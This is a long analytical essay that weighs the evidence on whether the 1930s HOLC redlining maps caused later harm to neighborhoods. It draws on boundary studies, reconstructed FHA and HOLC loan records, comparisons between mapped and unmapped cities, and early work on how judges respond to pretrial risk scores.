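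Mello and Cho also ran a placebo test on lines that HOLC drew between two zones with the same grade, and found no jump in violence there. This is evidence against the idea that any line on a HOLC map marks an old physical division, such as a highway or a railway, that would affect crime by itself. It is much weaker evidence against the forecasting objection. If the mapmakers gave two neighboring zones the same grade because they correctly expected similar futures for them, there would be no jump at those lines whether or not the grades had any effect.

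The study is more useful for showing how much overlaying old maps on new data can mislead. Mello and Cho's boundary estimates are generally only 30 to 40% as large as the differences they find between blocks with different grades in the same city. They calculate that the maps would explain about 8% of today's gap in exposure to gun violence between Black and Hispanic people and white people, and about 5% of the gap between people below and above the poverty line. These shares may be too high, since some of the jump at the lines probably predates the maps.

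## Were lenders avoiding the same neighborhoods before the maps existed?

Studies of the map lines start from later outcomes and work back to the maps. Researchers can also examine lending decisions from before the maps existed. If the FHA was already avoiding a neighborhood in 1935, a map that HOLC finished in 1937 cannot be why it began. The map could have become a reason later, but only if someone who made lending decisions saw it and acted on it. The extent to which decision-makers see a tool and act on it is called its uptake.

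HOLC made nearly all of its loans too early for the maps to guide them. The maps could have affected its resale of roughly 200,000 foreclosed houses, since most of those sales came after its staff had drawn the maps. Hillier reports that HOLC let the brokers who sold these houses follow local segregation standards, but nobody seems to have tested whether the map grades affected the sales. The maps could also have influenced the FHA and private lenders.

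### Loan records outside the FHA's reach

The FHA never published where within cities it insured mortgages, and it later destroyed those records. It also destroyed nearly all of its neighborhood rating maps, reportedly because of a lawsuit in 1969. For decades, scholars could read the agency's rules but could not check where it had insured mortgages.

Counties kept their own records of mortgages, because a buyer needs to know whether anyone else has a claim on the house. Price Fishback, Jonathan Rose, Kenneth Snowden and Thomas Storrs, a different team from the one behind the boundary study, used these records to reconstruct both agencies' lending in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*. They chose Baltimore, Peoria in Illinois, and Greensboro in North Carolina, where the counties had put images of the old records online. Baltimore's clerks had filed most FHA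 mortgages in every tenth volume, which cut the search from 500 volumes to about 50. In Greensboro, the researchers had to check every transaction.

The researchers found 11,751 HOLC loans made between June 1933 and June 1936, and 4,334 FHA-insured mortgages from May 1935 to April 1940. The HOLC count matches the agency's published totals. The FHA count is 96% of the published total for Peoria, 88% for Greensboro and 70% for Baltimore, where the official figure includes suburbs outside the city. The researchers located 97 to 98% of the properties and placed each one on the map HOLC later drew. Using names and addresses, they also found 61 to 78% of the borrowers in the 1930 or 1940 census, depending on the city and agency.

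The table gives the percentage of each agency's loans, and of all homeowners in 1940, in the zones that HOLC graded C and D.

| City | C: FHA-insured | C: HOLC loans | C: homeowners | D: FHA-insured | D: HOLC loans | D: homeowners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 23.9 | 39.9 | 33.8 | 1.6 | 23.2 | 23.4 |
| Peoria | 34.7 | 60.8 | 49.5 | 2.2 | 19.4 | 29.8 |
| Greensboro | 11.5 | 40.1 | 41.3 | 1.2 | 17.1 | 18.6 |

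The FHA percentages for D zones represent only about 72 mortgages in three cities over five years. HOLC made more than 2,600 loans in the same zones.

In 1935 and 1936, the FHA was already insuring very few mortgages in the areas that HOLC would later color red. The first FHA-insured mortgages in the sample date from spring 1935, and HOLC completed its maps of Baltimore in May 1937, Greensboro in June 1937 and Peoria in October 1938. The share of FHA-insured mortgages in areas that HOLC would grade C was about a quarter both before and after the maps.

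Baltimore offers a more specific check because HOLC first mapped the city earlier, probably in October 1936, and then graded many neighborhoods more harshly in its 1937 map. If the FHA had been following HOLC's judgments, its insurance should have fallen in those neighborhoods. Fishback and colleagues found that the pattern of FHA insurance there stayed much the same.

FHA insurance in D zones dipped slightly in 1938 and 1939. Fishback and colleagues think the timing fits the maps only loosely. In early 1938, Congress also allowed the FHA to insure 25-year mortgages on new houses. That drew its business towards A zones and ungraded land at the edge of the city, which would have lowered the D zones' share of its insurance even without the maps.

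Their figures for Baltimore allow a rough upper limit on the map's effect. The FHA insured about 57 mortgages in the city's D zones up to 1940. Suppose all of them came before May 1937, when the FHA had insured about 1,100 mortgages in Baltimore. The D zones' share would then have fallen from 5.2% before the map to zero afterwards. If the share would otherwise have held steady, the D zones lost about 126 of the 2,440 or so later mortgages because of the map. But if they had received insurance in proportion to their 23.4% of homeowners, they would have had about 830 mortgages, 770 more than they got. Even on this extreme assumption, the map would explain only about a sixth of the shortfall.

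### Who got the loans

Fishback and colleagues found only one FHA-insured mortgage to a Black borrower in Greensboro, which had about 1,300 Black homeowners in 1940. They found none in Peoria and 25 in Baltimore. They estimate that in Baltimore the FHA reached about 2% of Black homeowners and 8% of white ones. In contrast, Black people made up 21.5% of HOLC's borrowers in Greensboro, close to their 22.9% share of homeowners. In Baltimore they made up about 10% of HOLC's borrowers and 4% of homeowners.

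HOLC could still have discriminated despite these figures. The share of its borrowers who were Black depended partly on whose mortgages were in trouble, and the data don't include the people it turned away. Fishback and colleagues explicitly leave open whether HOLC treated Black applicants fairly.

Eleven of the 25 exceptions in Baltimore lived in Morgan Park, a well-off neighborhood that a Black college had developed for Black residents. Its deeds barred white occupants, its houses were suburban in style, and its streets did not connect with those of the adjacent white neighborhood, so the racial change the FHA feared was unlikely there. The agency would insure a few Black borrowers if they were prosperous and thoroughly segregated.

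The FHA selected on more than race and location. Fishback and colleagues compared homeowners listed on the same page of the census, typically 6 to 16 families living close together. Within these groups, FHA borrowers tended to have more expensive houses and to have moved since 1935. Congress wanted the agency to revive the building industry, and D zones had little room for new houses. Some of the shortage of FHA insurance there must therefore reflect the agency's preference for new construction.

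This affects how much of the FHA's pattern to call redlining. It matters much less for judging HOLC's maps, because the preference for new houses and the rules about race both came before the maps. There is also physical evidence that the FHA ruled out whole areas. On an FHA map of Greensboro in the National Archives, Fishback and colleagues found an unexplained red pencil line cutting the city roughly in half, with nearly all the FHA-insured mortgages on one side.

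### Private lenders before and after the maps

The FHA insured only a minority of mortgages, so its loans are weak evidence about most lending. HOLC's loans are indirect evidence about the rest, because HOLC bought its mortgages from private lenders. A HOLC loan in a future D zone generally means that a private lender had once been willing to lend there. Nearly a quarter of HOLC's Baltimore loans were in such zones. One of the Greensboro borrowers Fishback and colleagues traced was Hazel, a Black schoolteacher on a street that HOLC later colored red. The previous owner, who was also Black, had borrowed against the house from a local building and loan association in 1931.

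However, Hillier collects several signs that private lenders were already reluctant to lend in these areas. After Chicago's race riot of 1919, an official commission found that some lenders completely avoided areas where Black people lived. By 1932, a group of New York banks called the Mortgage Conference was circulating block-level maps and encouraging its members to avoid Black neighborhoods. In Philadelphia, a former insurance company appraiser named J. M. Brewer made a map in 1934 that marked where Jewish, Italian and Black residents lived. When HOLC's own staff came to grade Philadelphia's neighborhoods, they recorded that no mortgage money was available in several parts of the city.

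Hillier also studied Philadelphia mortgages from 1938 to 1950, after the map was made. The study covered a random sample of 500 properties from the whole city, plus every property in four small areas where three or more grades met. Worse-graded properties did not consistently have fewer mortgages, and no type of lender refused to lend in all the red areas. But each step down in grade was associated with an interest rate almost 0.4 percentage points higher in the citywide sample, and 0.22 to 0.24 points higher in three of the small areas. Rates at the time ran from 4 to 6%.

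The analysis accounted for earlier mortgage activity on each block but did not compare interest rates before and after the map, so the higher rates could be an effect of the grades or a continuation of what lenders already charged. Hillier thinks they probably reflect lenders' own views of risk, particularly in areas where Black people lived. The data also omit rejected applications and houses bought on installment contracts, a common last resort for people who could not get a mortgage. Even so, lenders were still making mortgages in the areas HOLC had colored red.

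Savings and loan associations were more flexible than the FHA. According to Fishback and colleagues, their leaders shared the FHA's prejudices about race and property values, but the associations responded to a supposed risk by asking for a larger down payment or a shorter term. So before the maps existed, the FHA was avoiding the future D zones almost completely, while many private lenders were avoiding them only in part.

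### Who could have seen a map?

HOLC's parent agency, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, authorized only 50 to 60 copies of each map. Hillier found that most went to the Board's and HOLC's own staff, and a few to other government bodies, including the FHA. The Board's policy was to give none to private interests, and it required HOLC's regional managers to return theirs. The maps were in color, often three feet by four, and expensive to copy. Several hundred lenders made mortgages in Philadelphia over the following decade, and only a handful of them had advised HOLC. Even those advisers may not have seen the finished maps. In *How the City Survey's Redlining Maps Were Made* (2022), which Fishback and colleagues draw on, the historian Todd Michney cites internal letters showing that HOLC staff avoided sharing finished maps with their consultants.

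Kenneth Jackson, who first connected the maps with redlining, concluded that private lenders had access to them. His main evidence was interviews with lenders around Newark in the late 1930s. Some apparently called "A and B" areas desirable and refused loans in "red and most yellow" ones. But government field agents wrote up the answers, and Hillier suspects that the lenders named towns and neighborhoods, which the agents translated into grades.

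In another document, the business manager of the Chicago Real Estate Board told the head of the mapping program that he hoped to "borrow" a map while the official was not looking. Hillier takes the joke as evidence that both men knew of a rule against sharing maps, while Aaronson and colleagues take it as evidence that people broke the rule, though it could easily be both.

Outsiders had some other ways to see the maps. Brown notes in *Pair HOLC Maps with FHA Maps to Tell a More Complete Story* that a trade magazine, *The Architectural Forum*, printed an unlabeled black-and-white version of the map of Lima, Ohio, in February 1938. The magazine told readers that anyone with a good reason could see the map of their own town by going to Washington. Fishback and colleagues also accept in their boundary study that a few maps probably leaked when HOLC officials showed them during talks. An official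 policy of secrecy is weak evidence about what people did informally. Still, a lender who wanted to check a particular street would have needed regular access to a detailed map, and nobody has shown that more than a few had it.

HOLC gave the FHA three or four copies of its finished maps at some point between 1937 and 1940, but the FHA may not have needed them. New Deal relief agencies had been surveying housing block by block, and had covered 152 cities by the end of 1935. In January 1935, eight months before HOLC's mapping began, the FHA published a study of Peoria with figures for all 1,167 of the city's blocks. The FHA was testing whether such data could help with "the risk rating of neighborhoods", and concluded that they could. In July 1935 it instructed staff to outline every block where at least 10% of households were non-white. These outlines showed where non-white households lived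 far more precisely than HOLC's D zones did, since most D-zone residents in the large northern cities were white.

But only 84 of the cities that HOLC mapped were among the 152. In the rest, as Fishback and colleagues acknowledge, FHA staff may well have consulted a HOLC map when one arrived. Baltimore is reassuring, because the FHA had no block data there until 1940 and still avoided the areas that HOLC would later grade D, perhaps by using rents as a guide. The period in which the FHA might have relied on HOLC maps for lack of block data was also fairly short. By 1942, after the census had published its own block figures, the FHA lacked block data for only 25 of the cities where HOLC had collected information.

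Private lenders had good reason to pay attention to the FHA because it decided where they could get its mortgage insurance. In January 1937, four months before HOLC finished its map of Baltimore, a lender in the city wrote in an FHA magazine that an insured mortgage on a block served as "a gauge by which to judge mortgage loans on other properties". He added that other Baltimore lenders used the same gauge. The only comparable statements from private lenders about HOLC grades come from the disputed interviews in Newark.

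### Shared methods and shared people

HOLC could have influenced lenders by teaching them to make their own maps, even if it never showed them its own. In August 1936, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board's journal reported that several hundred institutions had begun to keep "security maps" after its staff demonstrated the technique. Brown considers this the main way the Board spread redlining. According to South Side Weekly's *Following the Yellowlined Road*, the historian Louis Lee Woods also believes that HOLC's approach to appraisal shaped the FHA's underwriting. Jackson described a "free interchange" among HOLC, the FHA and private realtors. Jennifer Light has traced how mapping techniques passed from universities and private business into the federal programs.

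*The Roots of Redlining* (Winling and Michney, 2021) traces the practice to a network of academics, realtors and future officials who believed that a neighborhood's racial makeup affected its property values. Many of them had connections to an institute for the study of land that the economist Richard Ely founded at the University of Wisconsin in 1920. Winling and Michney conclude that it makes little sense to ask whether government or private industry was more to blame, because the same network developed the practice in both.

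Fishback and colleagues respond that spreading a technique is different from spreading a map. If a bank learned from the Board how to grade neighborhoods and drew its own lines, its lending would follow those lines, and a comparison across HOLC's lines could miss much of the effect. Testing the hypothesis also requires different dates because the instruction began before HOLC had finished many of its maps.

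The dates, however, make it unlikely that the FHA learned from HOLC. The FHA issued its first underwriting manual in November 1934. Brown found FHA rating maps of Racine and Kenosha, Wisconsin, dated 1934, with the same four colors HOLC later used. The legend of HOLC's 1936 map of Seattle repeats the labels from those FHA maps word for word, from "best" for green to "hazardous" for red, and the FHA's chief valuator in Seattle helped prepare the HOLC map. Another senior FHA valuator assisted with HOLC's 1937 map of Baltimore.

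This help was not routine, as Fishback and colleagues found an FHA employee among the named consultants in only 12 cities. But where it happened, HOLC's map may partly record where the FHA was already willing to insure. The close match in Baltimore between early FHA insurance and the later grades would then be a very direct form of codification, because someone from the FHA helped make the map.

Chicago has the only surviving FHA rating map that researchers have compared with HOLC's in detail, and even that is a copy redrawn by the city's housing authority. Agreement between the two maps is about four-fifths when weighted by population and around 60% when unweighted. *Legacies of Institutionalized Redlining* (Xu 2022) compares the maps, and Brown cites its finding that they agreed on the D grade in 85.6% of census tracts. But two agencies using similar criteria in the same segregated city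 would agree on a great deal without copying each other.

### What the early loans leave open

Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro differ in size and region, but Fishback and colleagues chose them because their records were online, so they are not a random sample. Perhaps the FHA relied more on HOLC's maps in cities where its own information was poor. The FHA had a national manual and research staff, so a completely different pattern elsewhere is unlikely, but three cities are not enough to rule one out.

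The loan data are also too coarse to contradict the boundary studies directly. Fishback and colleagues measured the share of insurance in whole zones, whereas the boundary studies look within a few hundred meters of a line. All the D zones together had around 72 FHA-insured mortgages, too few to detect a change in behavior on particular streets. The maps could also hardly have reduced the FHA's activity in D zones, because it was already insuring almost nothing there. The steady share in C zones is better evidence, because the FHA insured enough mortgages there for the maps to have reduced the number.

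A more serious limit is that the data stop in April 1940, three decades before the peak of the effect that Aaronson and colleagues estimate. Finding no change by 1940 does not rule out a later effect. If the FHA would have relaxed its standards in the 1940s without HOLC's maps, then the maps did harm by keeping the pattern in place. Fishback and colleagues think this unlikely, because the maps were soon out of date and the FHA kept updating its own information. Their inference is reasonable, but they have no loan records from those later decades to check it against.

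Other agencies may have used the maps for purposes besides mortgages. Hillier's list of recipients includes the federal public housing authorities, and Brown notes that Baltimore put nearly all of its first public housing in redlined neighborhoods between 1937 and 1940. The timing alone doesn't show that city officials used a map, and they could have found those neighborhoods without one. But if the maps did influence where public housing was built, a study of mortgages would miss that effect.

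Fishback and colleagues became slightly more cautious between versions. In the 2021 working paper, they concluded that the maps "had little effect" on where either agency was active. In the journal version, published in a 2024 issue, they write that the ways the maps could have affected lending were "likely quite limited".

Neither version implies that federal redlining had little effect. The authors hold the FHA responsible for most of what other scholars have attributed to HOLC. By the 1950s, the FHA and the Veterans Administration together insured about half of all outstanding home mortgages. The authors' evidence does not measure how Black neighborhoods would have fared if the FHA had insured mortgages there on equal terms. In Governing's *Redlining Didn't Happen Quite the Way We Thought It Did*, Hillier recalled worrying, twenty years earlier, that people would use the findings about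 HOLC to say that redlining "didn't really happen".

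## Did mapped cities fare differently from similar cities that were never mapped?

To measure whether a map left a whole city worse off, researchers need to compare mapped cities with cities that had no map. Loan records and boundary studies cannot show this. A gap between the two sides of a boundary may partly reflect money that moved a few streets away, and a map that hurt both sides equally would create no new gap.

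Comparing cities also helps test whether the mapmakers merely predicted decline that would have happened anyway. Every city had realtors who knew which streets were in decline, but only some cities had a federal map. If mapped and unmapped cities were otherwise alike, the realtors' knowledge cannot explain why the mapped ones did worse on average.

### The 40,000 cutoff

HOLC's parent agency chose to map only cities with at least 40,000 residents. The population figures came from the 1930 census, which was taken before HOLC existed, so no city could have adjusted its count to get a map or avoid one. Aaronson and colleagues found no evidence that officials had a strategic reason for choosing 40,000.

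They compared 27 mapped cities of 40,000 to 50,000 people with 26 unmapped cities of 30,000 to 40,000. In 1930, 48% of households in the mapped cities owned their homes, against 46% in the unmapped ones. By 1980, the figures were 55% and 58%. The difference-in-differences is

(55 − 48) − (58 − 46) = −5 percentage points.

Housing outcomes in the two groups of cities were largely similar from 1910 to 1940. Home ownership then rose in both groups, but more slowly in the cities HOLC had mapped. House values and rents also grew more slowly in those cities, and the Black share of the population grew faster.

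Aaronson and colleagues conclude that gains elsewhere in a city do not seem to have canceled the losses near the map lines. The harm would have to be widespread to lower homeownership across a whole city by 5 points. That is at least possible in these small cities, where HOLC graded almost 90% of census tracts C or D.

The result for Black share is harder to interpret. A map that steers lending from one neighborhood to another would not obviously change the racial makeup of the whole city, unless it prompted white residents to leave for the suburbs. The gap between mapped and unmapped cities also showed no sign of closing by 2010, although the gaps at the map lines had mostly closed by then. Perhaps the two groups of cities differed in some other way, such as how many jobs they had for Black migrants from the South.

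As a placebo test, Aaronson and colleagues compared two groups of unmapped cities: 103 with 25,000 to 35,000 people and 257 with 15,000 to 25,000. The groups did not diverge on three of the four outcomes. Home ownership did diverge between 1950 and 1970, but in favor of the larger cities, the opposite of the pattern at the 40,000 cutoff. This counts against the idea that larger cities always did worse, but it also shows that home ownership can diverge between size groups without any map, which makes the 5-point estimate less secure.

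HOLC also did not apply the cutoff consistently. Faber (2020) counted 31 cities with more than 40,000 people that HOLC never graded, including Washington, D.C., and 118 places below 40,000 that it did grade. Some of the smaller places, such as Harrison, New Jersey, lay inside a map of a whole county. Aaronson and colleagues dropped these exceptions and used only mapped cities above the cutoff and unmapped cities below it. If HOLC had reasons for making the exceptions, the remaining cities may be less comparable than they appear.

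The two groups also differ in location, because Aaronson and colleagues left out unmapped cities within 50 miles of a mapped one, in case the map had affected them too. The unmapped group therefore contains only fairly isolated cities, while the mapped group includes Perth Amboy, New Jersey, which is close to New York. Cities near a much larger one may well have developed differently from isolated ones after the war for reasons unrelated to HOLC.

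### Crime and segregation

Anders (2023), in *The long run effects of de jure discrimination in the credit market*, used the same cutoff to study crime and found that mapping a city increased its present-day crime rate. A second analysis, using the map lines in Los Angeles, found that redlining also affected which neighborhoods have more crime. Anders identifies greater segregation and lower educational attainment as channels. The Los Angeles analysis has the usual weakness of boundary studies. The city comparison avoids that weakness but relies on cities with populations near 40,000, so it provides little evidence about a city the size of Los Angeles.

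Faber studied segregation with a much larger sample, of up to 652 cities and towns in a given year. Faber used difference-in-differences to compare places that HOLC had appraised with places it had not, with data starting in 1920. One measure was the dissimilarity index, the percentage of either group that would have to change neighborhoods for Black and white residents to be evenly spread. Segregation rose in both kinds of place between 1940 and 1960, but more steeply in the appraised ones. According to *We Built This*, an earlier conference version, the dissimilarity index was 10.9 points higher in appraised places in 2010, and the Black share of a typical Black resident's neighborhood was 14.8 points higher. In the published article, these gaps are 12 and 16 points.

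These differences were measured in 2010, so they include any gap that existed before the maps. The larger problem is that most big cities had maps and most small towns did not. Big industrial cities also received most of the Black families who left the South in those decades, so their segregation would probably have risen faster even without the maps. Faber reports that the results hold among cities near the 40,000 cutoff, which is the more convincing comparison.

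In one check, Faber found that neither the percentage of a city that HOLC appraised nor the percentage given each grade predicted later segregation well. Faber takes this to mean that what mattered was whether HOLC appraised a city at all. But if the maps worked by cutting off credit to red areas, cities with more red should have changed more. Some other difference between the cities HOLC chose and the ones it passed over would explain the lack of that pattern at least as well.

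### Drawing maps for cities that had none

An average for a whole city can hide opposite effects in different neighborhoods. To estimate the effect of each grade, researchers need to know which neighborhoods HOLC would have colored red in a city it never mapped. Hynsjö and Perdoni (2024), in *Mapping Out Institutional Discrimination*, used machine learning to predict this.

They divided the mapped cities into hexagons about the size of a city block and gave a hexagon a HOLC grade if one color covered at least 75% of it. They then trained a random forest on 1930 census data to reproduce the grades. A random forest is a large set of decision trees, here 500. Each tree uses a different random sample of the data and sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no splits, such as whether the average rent is above some amount. The forest predicts the grade that most trees give. The inputs were 47 census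 variables, including race, rents, occupations and radio ownership. Most were entered several times, for the hexagon, its surroundings, its city and its county.

Hynsjö and Perdoni held back a random quarter of the hexagons to test the forest. It assigned the correct grade to 91.3% of them, while an ordered logit, a standard statistical model for ranked categories, graded 63.4% correctly. In cities of under 60,000 people, the forest's accuracy was still 89.5%.

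They then used the forest to predict grades in 49 unmapped cities of 30,000 to 40,000 people, and compared these with 52 mapped cities of 40,000 to 60,000. They left out suburbs of big cities on both sides of the cutoff. Their own illustration is Phoenix, which had a map, and Raleigh, which didn't. To estimate the effect of a D grade, they compare the change in Phoenix's D areas with the change in the parts of Raleigh that would have received a D:

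β<sub>D</sub> = (change in D areas of mapped cities) − (change in would-be D areas of unmapped cities).

They repeat this for each grade. The table gives their estimates of how much each grade changed neighborhoods between 1930 and 1940, with house values converted from logarithms to percentages.

| Grade | Black share | Home ownership | House values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.2 points | +8.0 points | +10.6% |
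| B | +0.3 points | +1.0 point | 0% |
| C | +0.1 points | −1.0 point | −5.4% |
| D | +1.3 points | −1.2 points | −7.8% |

Hynsjö and Perdoni warn against trusting the results for A areas, which make up only about 3% of the sample and were already changing differently before the maps were drawn. In D areas, the rise in Black share has the strongest statistical support, while the fall in home ownership is only marginally significant.

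A boundary study can miss much of the effect on house values. If a C grade lowered values by 5.4% and a D grade by 7.8%, the grades would add only about 2.4 percentage points to the gap at a C–D line, less than a third of the D side's loss.

The estimated harm was concentrated in Black neighborhoods. In D areas where at least half the residents were Black, the maps lowered house values by about 12% and home ownership by 3.7 percentage points. Hynsjö and Perdoni found no significant effect of a D grade in immigrant neighborhoods, although HOLC's forms also treated certain immigrants as a bad influence. In a small sample of people they traced from the 1930 census to the 1940 census, white residents of D areas were 3.3 percentage points more likely to have moved to another neighborhood if their city had a map. There was no such difference for Black residents.

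For later years, Hynsjö and Perdoni used property deeds, which give sale prices from 1965 onwards. The maps still lowered house values in C and D areas until about 1980, but the effect was no longer detectable from the mid-1980s. Congress passed three laws between 1974 and 1977 to widen access to mortgages, and Hynsjö and Perdoni suggest that these may have offset the maps' effect. The timing fits, but the laws applied to mapped and unmapped cities alike, so comparing the two groups can't show whether the laws ended the effect or it faded on its own.

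They conclude that the maps have no meaningful effect on American neighborhoods today, but one of their results is an exception. In low-income D areas, home ownership was still 5.6 percentage points lower in 2010 than in similar areas of unmapped cities, and the gap had hardly changed since 1960.

Wichert's conference draft, *Sorting or Siting?*, also predicts grades for unmapped cities. It finds that the maps increased racial segregation in both the short and long run, but it finds no evidence that heat or flood risks are concentrated in the neighborhoods the maps affected.

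### What the comparison holds constant

Raleigh had no HOLC map, but its lenders shared the prejudices of lenders elsewhere, and the FHA operated there too. Mapped and unmapped cities both had these sources of discrimination, so the comparison leaves out their effect. Hynsjö and Perdoni say that measuring the full effect of discrimination would require a set of cities with color-blind lending, and there were none.

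Any racial bias in the maps cancels out as well. If HOLC gave a block a lower grade because Black families lived there, the random forest will have predicted lower grades for similar blocks in Raleigh. The estimates therefore measure the effect of having a map when the neighborhoods and prejudices are the same.

The comparison also cancels out, at least in part, the effect of the mapmaking technique that HOLC's parent agency taught to lenders, because a lender in Raleigh could learn it as easily as one in Phoenix.

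### How far to trust the estimates

The sample has thousands of hexagons but only 101 cities, and HOLC decided city by city whether to make a map. Hexagons in the same city share its employers and its local slump or boom, so they are not independent evidence. Hynsjö and Perdoni's main results allow for this within each year but treat 1930 and 1940 in the same city as unrelated. They also report a stricter version that links the two years, which typically makes the margins of error about 40% wider. If that applies to house values in D areas, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 18% to a rise of 3%. The rise in Black share would probably still be distinguishable from zero.

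Another weakness of house values is that the census only began recording them in 1930, so nobody can check whether they were already moving differently in the two groups of cities. Hynsjö and Perdoni instead look at other measures, which mostly moved in parallel in B, C and D areas between 1920 and 1930.

They also tested seven placebo cutoffs between 50,000 and 80,000 and found no consistent differences. At the real cutoff, they found no effects on outcomes the maps should not have changed, such as the marriage rate. City size alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. However, tests at other cutoffs cannot detect a different policy that also began at 40,000.

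The FHA is the most obvious source of such a policy. Hynsjö and Perdoni (2022), in *The Effects of Federal “Redlining” Maps*, an earlier version of the study, assume that the FHA behaved the same way in both groups of cities, except that it had HOLC's maps for only one group. They know of no evidence that its practices changed at the cutoff of 40,000 residents. But the FHA destroyed most of its records, so the lack of evidence is not very reassuring. If it sent more staff to cities above the cutoff or drew more of its own maps there, the estimates would include the effects as if they were HOLC's.

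The predicted grades may be less accurate in unmapped cities than the 91% figure suggests. Hynsjö and Perdoni measured that accuracy on hexagons picked at random from mapped cities, so most of the test hexagons had neighbors in the training data. Using only a hexagon's own census figures, the forest was right 68% of the time. Adding averages for the surrounding area raised this to about 90%, partly because HOLC graded areas rather than single blocks. But adjacent hexagons also have nearly identical surroundings, so the forest could often get a test hexagon right by matching it to a neighbor whose grade was in the training data. It could not do this in Raleigh, which had no graded hexagons. Hynsjö and Perdoni say their results hold up under other ways of drawing the test sample, but the most relevant test would leave out whole cities.

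Ordinary mistakes would mostly blur the differences between grades. More worryingly, the forecasting objection may apply here too. For example, a street in Phoenix and one in Raleigh might look the same in the 1930 census, both a little too prosperous for a D. Realtors in each city know that the owners are trying to sell. In Phoenix they tell HOLC, which colors the street red, and the forest, trained on Phoenix's map, predicts a D. In Raleigh the forest predicts a C from the census alone. The D group in Phoenix then includes a street that was about to decline, while the D group in Raleigh omits a similar one. House values would fall faster in Phoenix's D areas even if nobody ever looked at the map.

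Hynsjö and Perdoni checked that wrongly graded hexagons did not differ much in their 1930 characteristics or earlier trends, but this can't rule out differences the census did not record. Their placebo cutoffs can't rule these out either, because the forest was trained on the cities on both sides of them.

The forecasting criticism doesn't apply to averages for whole cities, because they don't depend on which street got which grade. Aaronson and colleagues are therefore right to call their city comparison "fully immune" to it. But when Hynsjö and Perdoni estimated a single effect for whole cities in 1940, they found nothing significant. The maps may have moved value around within cities, with gains in the best areas offsetting losses in the worst. The 1940 results can't distinguish this from the possibility that the maps did nothing and the mapmakers knew which areas were rising and which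 were falling.

### Which claims about the maps conflict?

Markley (2024), in *Federal ‘redlining’ maps*, divides the scholarship into "HOLC Culpablism", which holds that the maps did much to shape later segregation and inequality, and "HOLC Scepticism", which doubts it. Markley traces the first camp to Kenneth Jackson and the second to Amy Hillier in an earlier version of the article, a chapter of the dissertation *Planning Spatial Obsolescence*. Hynsjö and Perdoni place their results between the two camps.

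Part of the dispute is about who invented redlining. Markley treats it as settled that HOLC did not, and that HOLC did not redline when it refinanced mortgages. Neither point conflicts with the estimates of harm, because maps drawn after redlining began could still have made it worse.

The camps also disagree about racial bias in how HOLC drew the maps. Economists have estimated that such bias explains at most 4 to 20% of the concentration of Black households in D zones, but they treated low house values as a separate reason for a low grade. Markley objects that appraisers had marked down houses because Black people lived nearby, so the low values were partly a product of race. This objection is a good reason not to treat an estimate of bias in HOLC's mapmaking alone as a limit on discrimination in general.

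The claims conflict over what the maps had added by 1940. Hynsjö and Perdoni estimate that a D grade had lowered house values by about 8% by then. But Fishback and colleagues found that the FHA was already avoiding such areas, so for the maps to have caused the drop, private lenders or buyers would have had to react to them within a few years. Few private lenders or buyers are known to have seen the maps.

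City size might explain part of the discrepancy. Hynsjö and Perdoni point out that the FHA's block data mostly covered larger cities, so the agency may have relied more on HOLC in small ones. But Greensboro is one of their 52 mapped cities and one of the three cities in the loan study. There, the FHA was avoiding the areas that HOLC would grade D before HOLC had finished the map. This makes the FHA a less likely channel, though evidence from one city can't refute an average over 52.

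The studies also differ on how large the effect was and how long it lasted, even when they use the same cutoff. Aaronson and colleagues find that home ownership in whole cities was 5 points lower by 1980. Hynsjö and Perdoni estimate that it fell by 1.1 points in D areas in 1980, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and they find no significant effect in C areas. C and D areas made up most of these cities, so it is hard to see where a 5-point loss could have come from. The samples differ somewhat, but the 5-point figure looks fragile. The two studies agree more on house values up to about 1980. After that, Aaronson and colleagues still find an effect at the lines between B and C zones, while Hynsjö and Perdoni find none.

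According to Markley's dissertation, a neighborhood's home values since 1980 have been much more strongly related to its Black population share than to its HOLC grade. Markley concludes that scholars should treat the maps as reflecting ideas about race and value rather than determining what happened. But the comparison probably understates the maps' role. If a D grade raised a neighborhood's Black share, and appraisers then marked down its houses because of that increase, the analysis would attribute the loss to racial makeup and not to the grade. Still, the finding is a reason not to use the old grades as a measure of racism in housing today.

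Hillier writes for Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that dozens of public health studies since 2020 have linked the maps to outcomes from heart disease to how much older adults walk. In April 2025, Carolyn Swope, Markley, Shannon Whittaker and Hillier criticized this work in the *American Journal of Public Health*. They argue that such studies have taught us nothing about how or why the maps contributed to present inequities. They ask researchers to acknowledge that the maps had limited direct effects, and to study other causes such as zoning, evictions and urban renewal.

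Their criticism is strongest against studies that overlay the maps on present-day health data, which have no counterfactual, and weaker against the comparisons between mapped and unmapped cities. Those comparisons could be tested directly if cities like Raleigh have surviving records similar to the county mortgage books that Fishback and colleagues used in Greensboro. The records would show whether, after the late 1930s, lenders pulled back from D areas in mapped cities but kept lending in areas of unmapped cities that would have been graded D.

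## Do risk scores change what judges decide?

Much of the argument about the HOLC maps is about whether lenders used them, because researchers have found so few private lenders who saw one. It is easier to study whether judges use risk scores, because staff score each defendant with a fixed formula and report the result to the judge, and the court records the decision. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?*, report that the vast majority of places using these tools before trial offer them only as advice, so judges there are free to disagree.

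A tool can influence a judge by predicting how likely a defendant is to miss court or be rearrested, by recommending what to do about that risk, or both. The same prediction can support very different recommendations. Most courts introduced predictions and recommendations together, so their effects are hard to separate.

### Kentucky adds a recommendation

Kentucky's pretrial officers scored defendants with the same checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions from March 2011 to June 2013. A pending case added 7 points, for example, and a prior felony conviction added 1. Totals of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Officers gave judges the risk level but not the points. Within 24 hours of booking, an officer described the case to a judge by phone, and the judge set bail in a few minutes.

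In June 2011, House Bill 463 added a recommendation that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, but it made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. It also made the risk level a mandatory part of the call. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk."

Megan Stevenson, an economist and legal scholar, first studied the law in a 2018 article that compared decisions before and after it. Judges considerably changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants who got out of jail before trial rose only a little. Some defendants can pay bail, so dropping the requirement doesn't always change whether they go home. Both changes faded over the following years as judges returned to their old habits. In a later policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) stress that the effects of these tools depend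 on how judges use them.

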